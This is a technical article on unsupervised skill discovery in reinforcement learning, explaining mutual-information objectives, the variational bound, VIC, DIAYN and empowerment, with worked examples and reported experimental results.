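# Learning skills from diversity alone in single-agent reinforcement learning: variational intrinsic control, DIAYN and what they leave open

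## Skills, mutual information and the discriminator

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting in an environment. At each step the agent is in some state (for a simulated robot, the angles and speeds of its joints) and takes an action (torques on those joints). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted slightly.

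Unsupervised skill discovery trains an agent without a task reward, in the hope that it will learn a repertoire of distinct behaviours that can be used afterwards. The policy π(a|s,z) usually takes a second input besides the state, a latent variable z that has no meaning of its own. The algorithm samples z from a distribution p(z), called the skill prior, and holds it fixed for an episode or a set number of steps. Each value of z corresponds to one skill. For example, a simulated animal may learn to run forwards with one value and flip onto its back with another.

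The approach took its present form in two papers. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) introduced a method called VIC in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, and two years later Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) presented DIAYN, which is short for their paper's title, *Diversity Is All You Need*. Both methods train a second network, the discriminator, which takes visited states as input and outputs a probability for each skill. The agent earns reward when the discriminator assigns high probability to the skill that is running. This reward does not depend on whether the skills are useful, so it is an open question whether they differ in ways people care about, together reach most of the environment, or help with a later task.

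Eysenbach and colleagues give practical reasons for starting without a reward. In many environments the reward is zero until the agent reaches a goal by chance, so an untrained agent has nothing to learn from. When a person has to judge the behaviour, each judgement takes up that person's time, while steps in a simulator take almost none. Hand-written reward functions often fail to produce the intended behaviour. A long task also takes fewer decisions if a high-level controller can choose among learned skills instead of individual torques. But practice without a reward helps only if later tasks need the skills it produced, and on a physical robot every step wears the hardware.

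### Mutual information, written two ways

The scheme needs a number for how easy the skills are to tell apart, and information theory supplies one. Let Z be the skill and S a state that the agent visits while running it. Entropy measures uncertainty:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a draw from ten equally likely outcomes about 3.32 bits, to take the figures in the tutorial by Belikov (2026), *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. Logarithms to base 2 give bits. Natural logarithms, written ln, give nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The conditional entropy H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about the skill that remains, on average, after an observer has seen the state. Mutual information is the difference between the two, and it comes out the same with the variables swapped:

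I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

*Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) calls the version with H(Z) the reverse form and the version with H(S) the forward form. The reverse form is large when many skills are in use and each can be recognised from the states it reaches. The forward form is large when the skills together visit many states but the states each one visits are predictable.

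A small example shows that the two forms give the same value. Suppose there are four skills, each drawn with probability 1/4. Skill 1 leads to the red room, skill 2 to the blue room, and skills 3 and 4 both lead to the green room. In the reverse form, H(Z) is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The red and blue rooms each identify the skill, but the green room, reached half the time, leaves skills 3 and 4 equally likely. H(Z|S) is therefore half of ln 2, or 0.347 nats, and the difference is 1.040 nats. In the forward form, the rooms have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so H(S) is 1.040 nats. H(S|Z) is zero because each skill always ends in the same room, so the difference is again 1.040 nats.

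The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but the choice between them matters a good deal in practice because each contains distributions that are not known in advance. The reverse form needs p(z|s), the probability of each skill given a state, which can be learned as a classifier over a short list of labels. The forward form needs two distributions over states, p(s|z) and p(s), which are hard to learn because states may be camera images or vectors with a hundred entries. Belikov makes the same point with single actions on a grid, where a central cell has four possible next cells but only one action explains any given move between neighbours. VIC and DIAYN both use the reverse form.

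Some methods still use the forward form because it contains H(S) as a separate term, which an algorithm can increase directly to make the agent explore more. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on a family of contrastive methods that use the forward form for this reason. Since the two forms are equal, any advantage has to come from the approximations each one permits.

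### From the bound to a reward

Even the easier distribution, p(z|s), is out of reach for an exact calculation, because it depends on every skill and on all the ways each skill might arrive at s. The way round this dates from 2003, when Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, derived a lower bound on mutual information for noisy communication channels. The derivation is short. Write E for the average over skills drawn from p(z) and states visited under them. By the definition of conditional entropy,

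I(S;Z) = H(Z) + E[log p(z|s)]

Now bring in any other distribution over skills, q(z|s), which here will be the output of the discriminator. Adding and subtracting its logarithm changes nothing:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)] + E[log p(z|s) − log q(z|s)]

The last term is an average, over states, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(z|s) and q(z|s), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It can never be negative. The logarithm is a concave function, so for any one state the average of log(q/p) under p is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, which is at most log 1, or zero. Flip the sign and the divergence is at least zero. Dropping it leaves the variational lower bound:

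I(S;Z) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)]

Finally, H(Z) is itself an average, −E[log p(z)], so the right-hand side becomes E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]. Everything inside the brackets is now computable. The algorithm knows which skill it drew, it knows the prior, and it can read q(z|s) off the discriminator. It therefore pays the agent

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

for a visited state, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method that raises the average of r raises the bound. The environment's own dynamics enter only through the states that the agent happens to visit, so nobody has to model them.

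The gap between the bound and the mutual information is exactly the divergence dropped in deriving the bound. The gap is zero when q(z|s) equals p(z|s), and training the discriminator as an ordinary classifier, with the drawn skill as the correct label, shrinks it. Barber and Agakov likewise alternated two updates, one for the encoder that produces the signal and one for the decoder that recovers the source. In one test they encoded images of the digits 1 and 8, each made of 196 numbers, with seven noisy binary units and reconstructed the images from the units' output. In skill discovery, the label z is the source, the policy and the environment together are the encoder, and the discriminator is the decoder.

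With four equally likely skills, for example, −log p(z) is ln 4 for every skill, so the reward varies only with the discriminator's output.

| Probability the discriminator puts on the running skill | Reward in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 (certain and right) | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 1.03 |
| 0.25 (uniform guess) | 0 |
| 0.01 (confident and wrong) | −3.22 |

The reward can't exceed the logarithm of the number of skills, but it has no minimum, and a single mistake in which the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.01 cancels more than two perfect identifications. True mutual information is never negative, but the variational bound on it can be if the discriminator is bad enough. Barber and Agakov left a few such results out of one of their plots. Even with a perfect discriminator, individual rewards can be negative when a skill reaches a state that other skills visit more often.

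With a uniform prior, the term −log p(z) is a constant. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out and gives agents log q(z|s) on top of a reward for winning a game. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the constant because episodes can end early. Without it, every reward is zero or negative, so the best an agent can do is end the episode at once. With it, they argue, the reward is non-negative as long as the discriminator beats chance. This holds only at states where the discriminator beats chance, not wherever it does so on average, but the constant still gives agents an incentive to stay alive.

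In *Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration*, Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) raise 2 to the power of the average reward, measured in bits, and call the result the number of skills learned. It is an effective number, equal to N if the discriminator always identifies each of N skills and 1 if it cannot tell them apart at all. In the example with three rooms, a perfect discriminator gives 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8. The result is below 3 because half of all draws go to the green room. Drawing skills 3 and 4 half as often as the other two would bring it to exactly 3, which is an argument for letting the algorithm learn the prior, as VIC can, instead of keeping it fixed, as DIAYN does.

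Eysenbach and colleagues also report an "effective number of skills", but they calculate it by exponentiating the entropy of the prior, H(Z), so it measures how many skills the algorithm still samples during training. Fifty identical skills under a uniform prior score 50 on this measure and 1 on the measure Strouse and colleagues use, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

### A game with a shared score

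Strouse and colleagues describe the joint training as a cooperative communication game. The algorithm draws a skill z, and the policy, given z, produces a trajectory that serves as a message. The discriminator decodes the skill from all or part of this message, such as the final state. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce messages that are easier to decode, while supervised learning trains the discriminator to decode them better. Both updates increase the log-probability of the correct label.

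At the start of training, the states visited reveal almost nothing about which skill is active, and the discriminator is near chance. Suppose that skill 2 drifts left slightly more often than the others. The discriminator learns this correlation, so the policy receives more reward for states on the left under skill 2 and goes left more consistently. Skill 2 then becomes easier to identify, which reinforces the pattern. Small chance differences grow into distinct behaviours in this way, and which behaviour goes with which label is arbitrary.

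Adversarial training also uses a network called a discriminator, but it has the opposite structure. In a generative adversarial network, one network generates images and the other tries to distinguish them from real photographs, so a gain for one is a loss for the other. The solution is a saddle point, a maximum for one network and a minimum for the other, and training can circle it without settling. A system can combine both structures. According to *UpSkill* (2026), InfoGAN adds a variational bound of the same kind to adversarial training, so that a code fed to the generator controls a visible feature, such as the stroke thickness of a handwritten digit. *UpSkill* applies the mutual-information objective to language models to get structured variety among their answers.

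Eysenbach and colleagues say the cooperative form avoids many of the instabilities of adversarial methods, and they found that changing the random seed made little difference to the skills. But stability isn't guaranteed, because the reward for a given state changes whenever the discriminator does. They call a proof of convergence for the general case "a very tall order".

Cooperation also has a drawback. Both networks do equally well with any readable code, even one based on trivial differences. If a slightly bent knee is enough to identify a skill, the training objective doesn't favor a bigger difference. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse, and they add a term for randomness in the actions to push the skills further apart. Rho and colleagues observe that the problem grows with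 the complexity of the body, because a complicated robot can differ in more ways that are meaningless. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) keeps the bound and the uniform prior but uses several discriminators, each restricted to its own part of the observations and each providing a separate reward.

### Empowerment

The idea of rewarding an agent for the information it can send into its surroundings is older than skill discovery. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, were looking for a utility function that would suit any organism or robot without redesign. They started from cases in which having more options is a good in itself. Players of Othello improved when they began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them, and money is useful to a person for much the same reason. Counting the available actions is too crude, however,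 because several actions may have the same effect and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the path from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings as a communication channel and defined empowerment as the capacity of that channel:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S′)

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the sensor reading after the last of them. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the sequence, so the result depends on the agent's situation and not on what the agent then decides to do. It is zero when nothing the agent does affects what it senses. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets the quantity as variety combined with controllability, meaning that many outcomes are possible and the agent can choose among them. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of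 states the agent can reach in n steps. For example, an agent in the middle of a grid with four moves can reach four states in one step, which gives two bits.

Put a skill z in place of the action sequence and this begins to look like the objective of VIC and DIAYN. The resemblance has led to some loose talk, which Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, clear up with a distinction. Potential empowerment is the maximum over all the sets of skills that an agent could have, and it belongs to a state. Effective empowerment is the information that one particular set of skills conveys from that state. Skill learning raises the effective kind. It doesn't send the agent looking for states where the potential kind is high. For skills that start from a given state, the quantities line up:

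average intrinsic reward ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment

The first gap comes from an imperfect discriminator and the second from an imperfect set of skills. Ji and colleagues use the left-hand side to estimate the right-hand side. One policy learns skills, and a second receives the estimate as its reward and travels to states from which many skills are possible. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, agents trained this way learned to build houses at night, when enemies appear, although DIAYN alone has no term that would favour building them.

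For the first decade the obstacle was computation, because the standard method for channel capacity, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, works by enumerating action sequences. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the enumeration with Barber and Agakov's bound. Their decoder is a neural network that predicts the whole action sequence from the states before and after it. In mazes of at most 400 states, small enough for the exact calculation, the approximate values peaked in the same places as the exact ones, although the approximation worked from images of 20 by 20 pixels. In larger worlds, where exact values were not available for comparison, an agent that simply moved towards higher estimated empowerment built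 a wall against flowing lava and kept away from a predator.

The action sequences in that calculation are open-loop, meaning that the agent chooses every action before the first step, without responding to what happens along the way. In a noisy environment, a fixed sequence cannot correct for an unexpected outcome, so the calculation underestimates how much the agent controls. Gregor and colleagues replaced the sequence with a closed-loop option, a policy that observes the state at every step, and kept the bound.

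## Variational intrinsic control: options told apart by where they end

Gregor and colleagues call a skill an option, an older term in reinforcement learning, and write its label as Ω instead of z. Their policy π(a|s,Ω) can choose any of the environment's actions or an added termination action, which ends the option in a final state, s_f. VIC compares options only by where they end, so two different routes to the same doorway count as one option.

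The objective is the mutual information between the option and its final state, given the starting state s₀:

I(Ω; s_f | s₀) = H(Ω | s₀) − H(Ω | s₀, s_f)

Every term depends on s₀ because an agent can do different things from different places. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for a few options that would help with one task. Gregor and colleagues wanted as many as possible, and they argued that the full set is smaller than it sounds because so many action sequences end in the same state. On an open grid with four moves, for example, the 1,048,576 sequences of ten moves end in only 121 cells.

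The label Ω can be a number from 1 to n, a string of binary digits or a vector of real numbers. Gregor and colleagues expected nearby vectors to produce similar behaviour, so a planner would only need to pick a vector close to the right one.

### Three options that are really two

Suppose that Ω₁ always ends in state s₁, while Ω₂ and Ω₃ both always end in s₂. Gregor and colleagues use this case to show that having three labels doesn't mean having three things to do. Each option has a certain ending, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of the final state. If the agent draws the three options equally often, it ends in s₁ a third of the time, which gives

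(1/3) ln 3 + (2/3) ln(3/2) ≈ 0.64 nats

Drawing Ω₁ half the time gives ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the most that two final states allow. How the agent divides the other half between Ω₂ and Ω₃ doesn't matter.

VIC can find this better prior by itself. Gregor and colleagues proposed two algorithms, and the first gives every option an explicit label, as in the example. One pass runs as follows, in the version that Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022) set out in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*:

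1. In state s₀, the agent draws an option Ω from the prior p(Ω|s₀).
2. It follows π(a|s,Ω) until the option terminates in s_f.
3. Supervised learning moves the discriminator q(Ω|s₀,s_f) towards the option that the agent drew.
4. The algorithm computes the intrinsic reward r = log q(Ω|s₀,s_f) − log p(Ω|s₀).
5. A reinforcement learning method updates the policy to increase r.
6. The same reward updates the prior.
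7. The final state becomes the next s₀.

The reward depends only on the option's start and end states. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, identifies this as the difference from DIAYN, which scores every state along the way.

Step 6 changes the prior's parameters θ in proportion to

(r − b(s₀)) ∇ log p_θ(Ω|s₀)

where b(s₀) is a running prediction of the reward from s₀. An option that earns more than predicted becomes more likely, and one that earns less becomes rarer. Since the average reward estimates the mutual information, b(s₀) doubles as an estimate of how much control the agent has from s₀.

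In the example, with a uniform prior and a perfect discriminator, Ω₁ earns ln 3, or 1.10 nats, because its final state identifies it completely. Ω₂ and Ω₃ each earn ln(3/2), or 0.41, because the discriminator can't distinguish them. The prediction b settles at the average, 0.64. Ω₁ earns more than this, so its probability rises until the agent draws it half the time, when all three options earn ln 2 and the prior stops moving. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove more generally that when the skills and the prior are both optimal, every skill in use earns the same average reward.

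### What a learned prior is for

Besides discounting duplicates, a learned prior can allow for options that don't always work. Ji and colleagues give an example with two possible final states, where one option always ends in s₂ and the other ends in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. The best prior draws the unreliable option with probability 2/5 instead of 1/2. This raises the mutual information only slightly, from 0.216 to 0.223 nats, but it shows that a uniform prior over a short list of labels can fall short of the maximum even when the policy is as good as it can be.

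Ji and colleagues also prove that a continuous label removes the problem. For example, if z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the policy can take the unreliable action whenever z is below 0.4. The prior stays fixed, and the policy determines how much of the range each behaviour gets. By this argument, a continuous label makes learning the prior unnecessary, and they note that the leading recent methods already use continuous uniform priors.

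Božić and colleagues are also concerned that options no longer combine into longer plans when the prior is fixed. A prior that depends on the state is in effect a high-level controller, because it chooses the next option based on where the last one ended. A fixed prior samples from the same distribution in every state. A continuous label doesn't obviously solve this problem, because the policy itself would have to learn what each value of z should mean in each state.

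Gregor and colleagues fixed the prior anyway when they tested the explicit algorithm. Most later methods also fixed it, partly because DIAYN reported that a learned prior collapses onto a few skills. The test used a grid world with 30 options and five actions (four moves and staying put). After each step, the environment pushed the agent in a random direction with probability 0.2, and the current option ended with probability 0.05. After training, different options took the agent to different small patches of the grid.

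### Why options need to watch where they are going

A second grid world illustrates why closed-loop options are useful. A narrow, safe corridor leads to an open square whose cells are coloured like a chessboard. Only left and right moves are safe on one colour, and only up and down moves on the other. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner where it stays stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, leaving the agent where it was.

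An agent that can see its position can always tell which moves are safe, but one that committed to its moves in advance can't tell whether the last move worked, so it can't tell the colour of its cell. For example, if moves succeed 80 percent of the time, the best ten-step plan avoids the trap with probability 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent.

Gregor and colleagues computed the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for plans of one to six steps. It was low in the square and fell as the plans grew longer, so an agent seeking open-loop empowerment would stay in the corridor. With closed-loop options, the square offers more empowerment than the corridor. They argue that the number of places an agent can reach in the square grows quadratically with the option's length, and their agent learned options that moved around safely inside it. The environment is contrived, but the limitation of open-loop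 options is general, and they compare it to crossing a city on foot with every step decided beforehand.

According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Capdepuy extended the definition of empowerment to closed-loop agents in 2011, before VIC, using a measure called directed information. VIC added a way to learn closed-loop options with function approximation.

### Where the explicit algorithm broke down

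Gregor and colleagues report that their first algorithm worked with linear functions and a small number of options but failed with neural networks. They blame the reward, which is noisy and keeps changing as the discriminator learns. They got the algorithm working by alternating between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. Even then, only some runs with continuous options succeeded.

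The other problem is exploration. When an agent reaches a state for the first time, the discriminator hasn't yet learned which option leads there and will probably guess wrong, so the agent earns a low reward and learns to stay away. As a result, the algorithm tends to refine the set of final states the agent already reaches, even though the objective favours adding more.

Both problems arise because the discriminator lags behind the policy. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) describes an earlier remedy, Skillset Empowerment, which gives the discriminator a description of the whole set of skills as an extra input. The method can then score a proposed set by how recognisable its skills would be to a discriminator trained on them, rather than by how well they fit the old skills. This makes the lower bound tighter than VIC's, but it takes more data because each candidate set needs many trial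 runs of its own.

### Implicit options

Gregor and colleagues' own remedy was a second algorithm, which does away with labels. The agent just acts, and its sequence of choices is the option. One network, π^p, chooses each action from the history so far. Another, π^q, sees the same history plus the final observation, and tries to work out which action the agent took. The reward for a trajectory is

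r = Σ_t [log π^q(a_t | history, final observation) − log π^p(a_t | history)]

An action earns reward if knowing where the trajectory ends makes the action easier to guess. For example, an agent might make two moves, each either up or right with equal probability. If it ends two cells to the right, both moves must have been right, so each earns ln 2, for a total of 1.39 nats. If it ends one cell up and one across, the first move could have been either, so it earns nothing. The ending and the first move together determine the second, which earns ln 2, so the total is 0.69. The average over all four paths is 1.04. Training therefore favours the two straight paths over the two that share an ending, until the agent reaches all three cells equally often and every trajectory earns ln 3, or 1.10.

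The inference network is much easier to train than the first algorithm's discriminator because its targets are real actions rather than initially meaningless labels. It can also learn from any trajectory, including random ones, so Gregor and colleagues added a separate update that trains it on exploratory behaviour. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) points out the further advantage that nobody has to choose the number of options in advance.

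The results were much better. In the table, the last column exponentiates the average intrinsic reward, which gives an effective number of final states.

| Environment | Steps per option | Average reward in nats | Effective number of final states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 grid | 25 | 6.0 | 403 |
| Three-dimensional world seen through images | 12 | 5.4 | 221 |
| Three pushable blocks, 6 × 6 grid | 15 | 7.1 | about 1,200 |
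| Pairs of handwritten digits | 10 | 4.6 | 99.5 |

In the four rooms, a random walk of this length rarely gets through the narrow doors. The trained agent went straight through them, and its end points covered the reachable cells almost evenly. In the environment with blocks, the agent first learned to move around and only later to push the blocks.

The digit experiment is the best test of whether the method measures control and not just visual variety. The agent sees two handwritten digits and can raise or lower either one, with 9 wrapping round to 0. After each action the environment shows a random image of each chosen digit, so there are billions of possible pictures but only 100 pairs the agent can choose. Ten actions are just enough to reach any pair, since each digit is at most five steps from its target. An effective number of 99.5 is therefore close to perfect, and the agent reached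 it without being told what the digits were. In a related test, adding two objects that drifted randomly around the four rooms did not change the empowerment the agent reached.

Gregor and colleagues also ran one test with an external reward. They let an agent practise in a 15 × 15 version of the four rooms, then placed a reward at a fixed location and trained the agent on the intrinsic reward plus 30 times the external one. It learned to collect the reward much faster than an agent trained on the external reward alone. They call this a proof of principle, which seems right, because the test used one small maze and the agents differed both in their earlier practice and in their training signal after the reward appeared.

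Gregor and colleagues used the implicit algorithm to compare open- and closed-loop options. They added random pushes to several grids and made the open-loop agent by giving its networks only the starting and final states. The figures for each kind of agent are again exponentials of the average reward, and the last column gives their ratio.

| Noisy grid | Steps per option | Closed-loop agent | Open-loop agent | Ratio |
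|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 45.9 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 19.0 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Four rooms, 9 × 9 | 9 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| No walls, 10 × 10 | 20 | 15.1 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| No walls, 10 × 10 | 10 | 12.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| No walls, 6 × 6 | 12 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| No walls, 6 × 6 | 6 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The gap widens with the size of the world, to almost tenfold in the largest. Extra time hardly helps the open-loop agent, because each extra step adds noise that it can't correct. Noise also hurts the closed-loop agent, whose figure for the same four rooms was 403 without it.

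Gregor and colleagues also had in mind an agent that seeks states with many options, like the one in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. Ji and colleagues compared that agent with two open-loop methods, including Mohamed and Rezende's, in an arena with a four-legged robot and a ball. When they defined empowerment over the robot's whole state, their agent walked to the middle, while the open-loop agents barely moved. When they defined it over the ball's position alone, their agent went to the ball, which the open-loop agents didn't do reliably. In Crafter, their agent unlocked 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements per episode, against about 5.5 for the best earlier agents trained without external rewards. These systems differ in many ways besides the closed loop, so the comparison isolates its effect less well than the table above does.

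### Control or luck?

Kwon argues that the implicit reward is biased in noisy environments. An implicit option is a whole trajectory, which includes the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions. The mutual information between a trajectory and its final state therefore has two parts. One measures how much the ending reveals about the actions, and the implicit reward estimates this part. The other does the same for the environment's responses:

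Σ_t log [ p(s_{t+1} | history, a_t, s_f) / p(s_{t+1} | history, a_t) ]

This is zero in a deterministic world, because every probability in it is 1, but not in a noisy one. Suppose a move succeeds 70 percent of the time and the agent needs ten successes in a row to reach a distant room. If we know the agent got there, every move must have succeeded, so each contributes ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. The implicit reward leaves out the total for the ten moves, 3.6 nats. The omission grows with distance, so the agent has too little reason to go far.

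Kwon's two corrections both estimate the missing term with learned models of the environment. One assumes a known number of states, while the other adds a little Gaussian noise to the states and fits a mixture of Gaussians, which also works when the number is unknown. Both lose one of VIC's advantages, that it needs no model of the environment. In deterministic grids, all three versions did equally well. In noisy grids, the original's options ended in nearby states, while those of the corrected versions spread over all reachable states.

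But whether this is a bias depends on what the reward should measure. Suppose a lever sends the agent to one of 100 rooms at random. An agent that always pulls it gets zero reward under the original definition, since the room carries no information about what the agent chose. Kwon's corrected reward is ln 100, because the trajectory includes the random jump. The corrected objective is the entropy of the final state, so it rewards the agent for randomness it doesn't control. If the aim is control, the original reward seems to be the better definition.

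A separate argument for the correction is that it helps agents explore. Kwon tested this in a noisy 15 × 15 grid with 35 rooms, where entering a room ends the episode. Ordinary rooms are worth 1 point, one special room is worth 100, and each step subtracts 0.1. Agents trained on the external reward alone, or with the original implicit reward added, learned a suboptimal policy. With the mixture-model correction, the agent headed for the special room and entered the nearest ordinary one only when bad luck had put the special room out of reach. This result doesn't depend on how one defines empowerment, and it is the best evidence for the correction, although it comes from a single environment.

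### Options that ignore the start

The discriminator in the explicit algorithm takes both s₀ and s_f as input, but it doesn't have to use s₀, and Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2020) found in *Relative Variational Intrinsic Control* that it usually doesn't. If option 1 always goes to the top-left corner and option 2 to the top-right, the final state alone identifies the option, so each option is just a destination. "Pick up the object in front of you" is a more useful skill than "go to this spot", but it ends in a different state each time, so the final state alone doesn't identify it.

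Their remedy is a second discriminator that sees only the final state. The agent earns the difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the running skill:

r = q(Ω | s₀, s_f) − q_abs(Ω | s_f)

In a long corridor, the skills "go to cell 3" and "go to cell 7" earn zero reward because both discriminators are always right. With "move two cells left" and "move two cells right", an agent that ends in cell 5 could have come from either side. The first discriminator, which also sees the start, identifies the skill with certainty, while the second gives it probability 1/2, so the reward is 1/2. If both discriminators are accurate, the logarithmic version of this reward measures I(s₀; Ω | s_f), the information that the start adds about the skill. This version is no longer a lower bound on mutual information, and it rises with the first discriminator's accuracy but falls with the second's.

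Baumli and colleagues trained 16 skills with each method on a simulated arm with two joints. Each VIC skill brought the arm to one fixed position wherever it began, and the arm rarely opened out, because VIC could tell 16 positions apart without the arm opening out. The relative skills instead turned each joint by a set amount from its starting angle, and together they covered more of the possible positions. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) also criticizes VIC, in more general terms, for not encouraging skills to travel far.

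The difference matters most in places the agent didn't see in training. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the bottom of the first room is hard to reach. When Baumli and colleagues placed the agent there, the VIC skills often did nothing, while the relative skills still moved it in consistent directions.

Baumli and colleagues then let a high-level controller choose between the trained skills and ordinary actions in six Atari games. Results were mixed, but on most games the controller learned faster with relative skills than with VIC skills or with ordinary actions alone. The comparison used three random seeds, with the best settings chosen separately for each method and game. They also kept a fixed uniform prior, which they list as a limitation because it assumes that every skill makes sense in every state.

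## DIAYN: the objective and the training loop

DIAYN keeps VIC's discriminator and its bound on mutual information but makes three changes. The discriminator scores every state a skill visits, not just the last one. The prior over skills stays fixed. Each skill should also act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. Eysenbach and colleagues credit these changes with extending the idea from grid worlds to simulated robots, one of which has a state with 111 dimensions.

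### The objective

Eysenbach and colleagues start from three requirements. First, the choice of skill should determine which states the agent visits. Second, an observer should be able to tell skills apart by those states rather than by the actions, because many actions have no visible effect. For example, an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move. Third, the actions should be as random as possible. A skill that acts randomly near another skill's states will keep entering them, so it has to move further away to stay recognisable.

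With A for the action, the objective is

F = I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S)

The first term is the mutual information between states and skills. H[A|S] is the entropy of the actions in a given state when all the skills are pooled. I(A;Z|S) measures how much the action reveals about the skill once the state is known. Subtracting it removes any credit for skills that differ only in their actions.

The last two terms collapse into one. By the definition of mutual information, I(A;Z|S) equals H[A|S] − H[A|S,Z], so H[A|S] cancels:

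F = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z]

Action entropy raises the objective only when it comes from randomness within a skill. Suppose two equally likely skills pass through the same state. If one always turns left there and the other always turns right, the pooled actions have an entropy of ln 2 (0.69 nats). But the action identifies the skill, so I(A;Z|S) is also ln 2 and the objective gains nothing. If both skills instead choose left or right with equal probability, the pooled entropy is still ln 2, but I(A;Z|S) is zero, so the objective gains the full ln 2.

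A different part of the algorithm handles each term of the reduced form. H[Z] is largest when the prior is uniform, so Eysenbach and colleagues make it uniform and leave it alone. The discriminator's reward lowers H[Z|S], the uncertainty about the skill that remains after seeing a state. The reinforcement learning method raises H[A|S,Z], the randomness of each skill's own actions. As in VIC, the discriminator q(z|s) stands in for the unknown p(z|s), which turns the objective into a lower bound:

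F ≥ H[A|S,Z] + E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

### The training loop

DIAYN trains its policy with soft actor-critic, a 2018 reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes reward plus a bonus for random actions, equal to the entropy of the policy's actions times a weight, α. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward and bonus the agent will collect from a given state. The algorithm also learns from stored experience, not just the latest episode, which Eysenbach and colleagues think is one reason DIAYN works on complicated robots.

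Eysenbach and colleagues set out the loop as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a skill z from the uniform prior and starts an episode.
2. The policy network receives the current state with z appended, and the agent samples an action from its output.
3. The environment moves to the next state, s′.
4. The discriminator outputs q(z|s′), and the agent earns r = log q(z|s′) − log p(z).
5. Soft actor-critic updates the policy to increase r plus the entropy bonus.
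6. A gradient step moves the discriminator's output for s′ towards the correct label, z.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the episode ends, after at most 1,000 time steps, and then the algorithm draws a new skill. One network holds all the skills. Eysenbach and colleagues had to widen its layers from 128 units to 300 before it could learn many different ones.

With 50 skills, p(z) is 0.02 and −log p(z) is ln 50, or 3.91 nats. The reward for one step is then:

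| Discriminator's probability for the running skill | Reward in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.81 |
| 0.02 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.001 | −3.00 |

The entropy term has a weight of one in the objective F, but the experiments use a weight α of 0.1, a mismatch that *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) also notes. A policy that chooses evenly among four actions has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. At a weight of one, this adds as much to the objective per step as raising the discriminator's probability from 0.25 to 1. At a weight of 0.1, it adds only as much as raising that probability from 0.87 to 1, so the agent gains far more from being recognisable than from acting randomly.

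Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a fixed reward, but here the reward for a state depends on what all the skills currently do. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) shows that this makes the objective convex, so maximizing it can end at a local maximum, where no small change to the skills increases diversity even though a quite different set would be more diverse. It notes, however, that all the local maxima may be close to the best one.

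### Can the reward be negative?

Eysenbach and colleagues keep the constant −log p(z), here 3.91 nats per step, in the reward so that agents don't gain by ending episodes early. In their thought experiment, every skill eventually breaks the robot's sensors, after which all states look alike. The discriminator can then only guess, so log q(z|s) is −3.91 at every later step. In practice, the experimenter would restart the episode when the sensors broke. Without the constant, the agent would gain by breaking its sensors, because the restart would spare it those negative rewards. Adding the constant makes the reward at each of those steps zero, so ending the episode there doesn't change the total reward.

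Their claim that the constant also keeps the reward from being negative is false, even with a perfect discriminator. For example, with two skills, skill 1 might spend 90 percent of its time in room A and 10 percent in room B, while skill 2 spends all its time in room B. When skill 1 is in room B, a perfect discriminator gives it a probability of only 1/11, because skill 2 is there ten times as often. The reward is then ln(1/11) + ln 2, or −1.70 nats.

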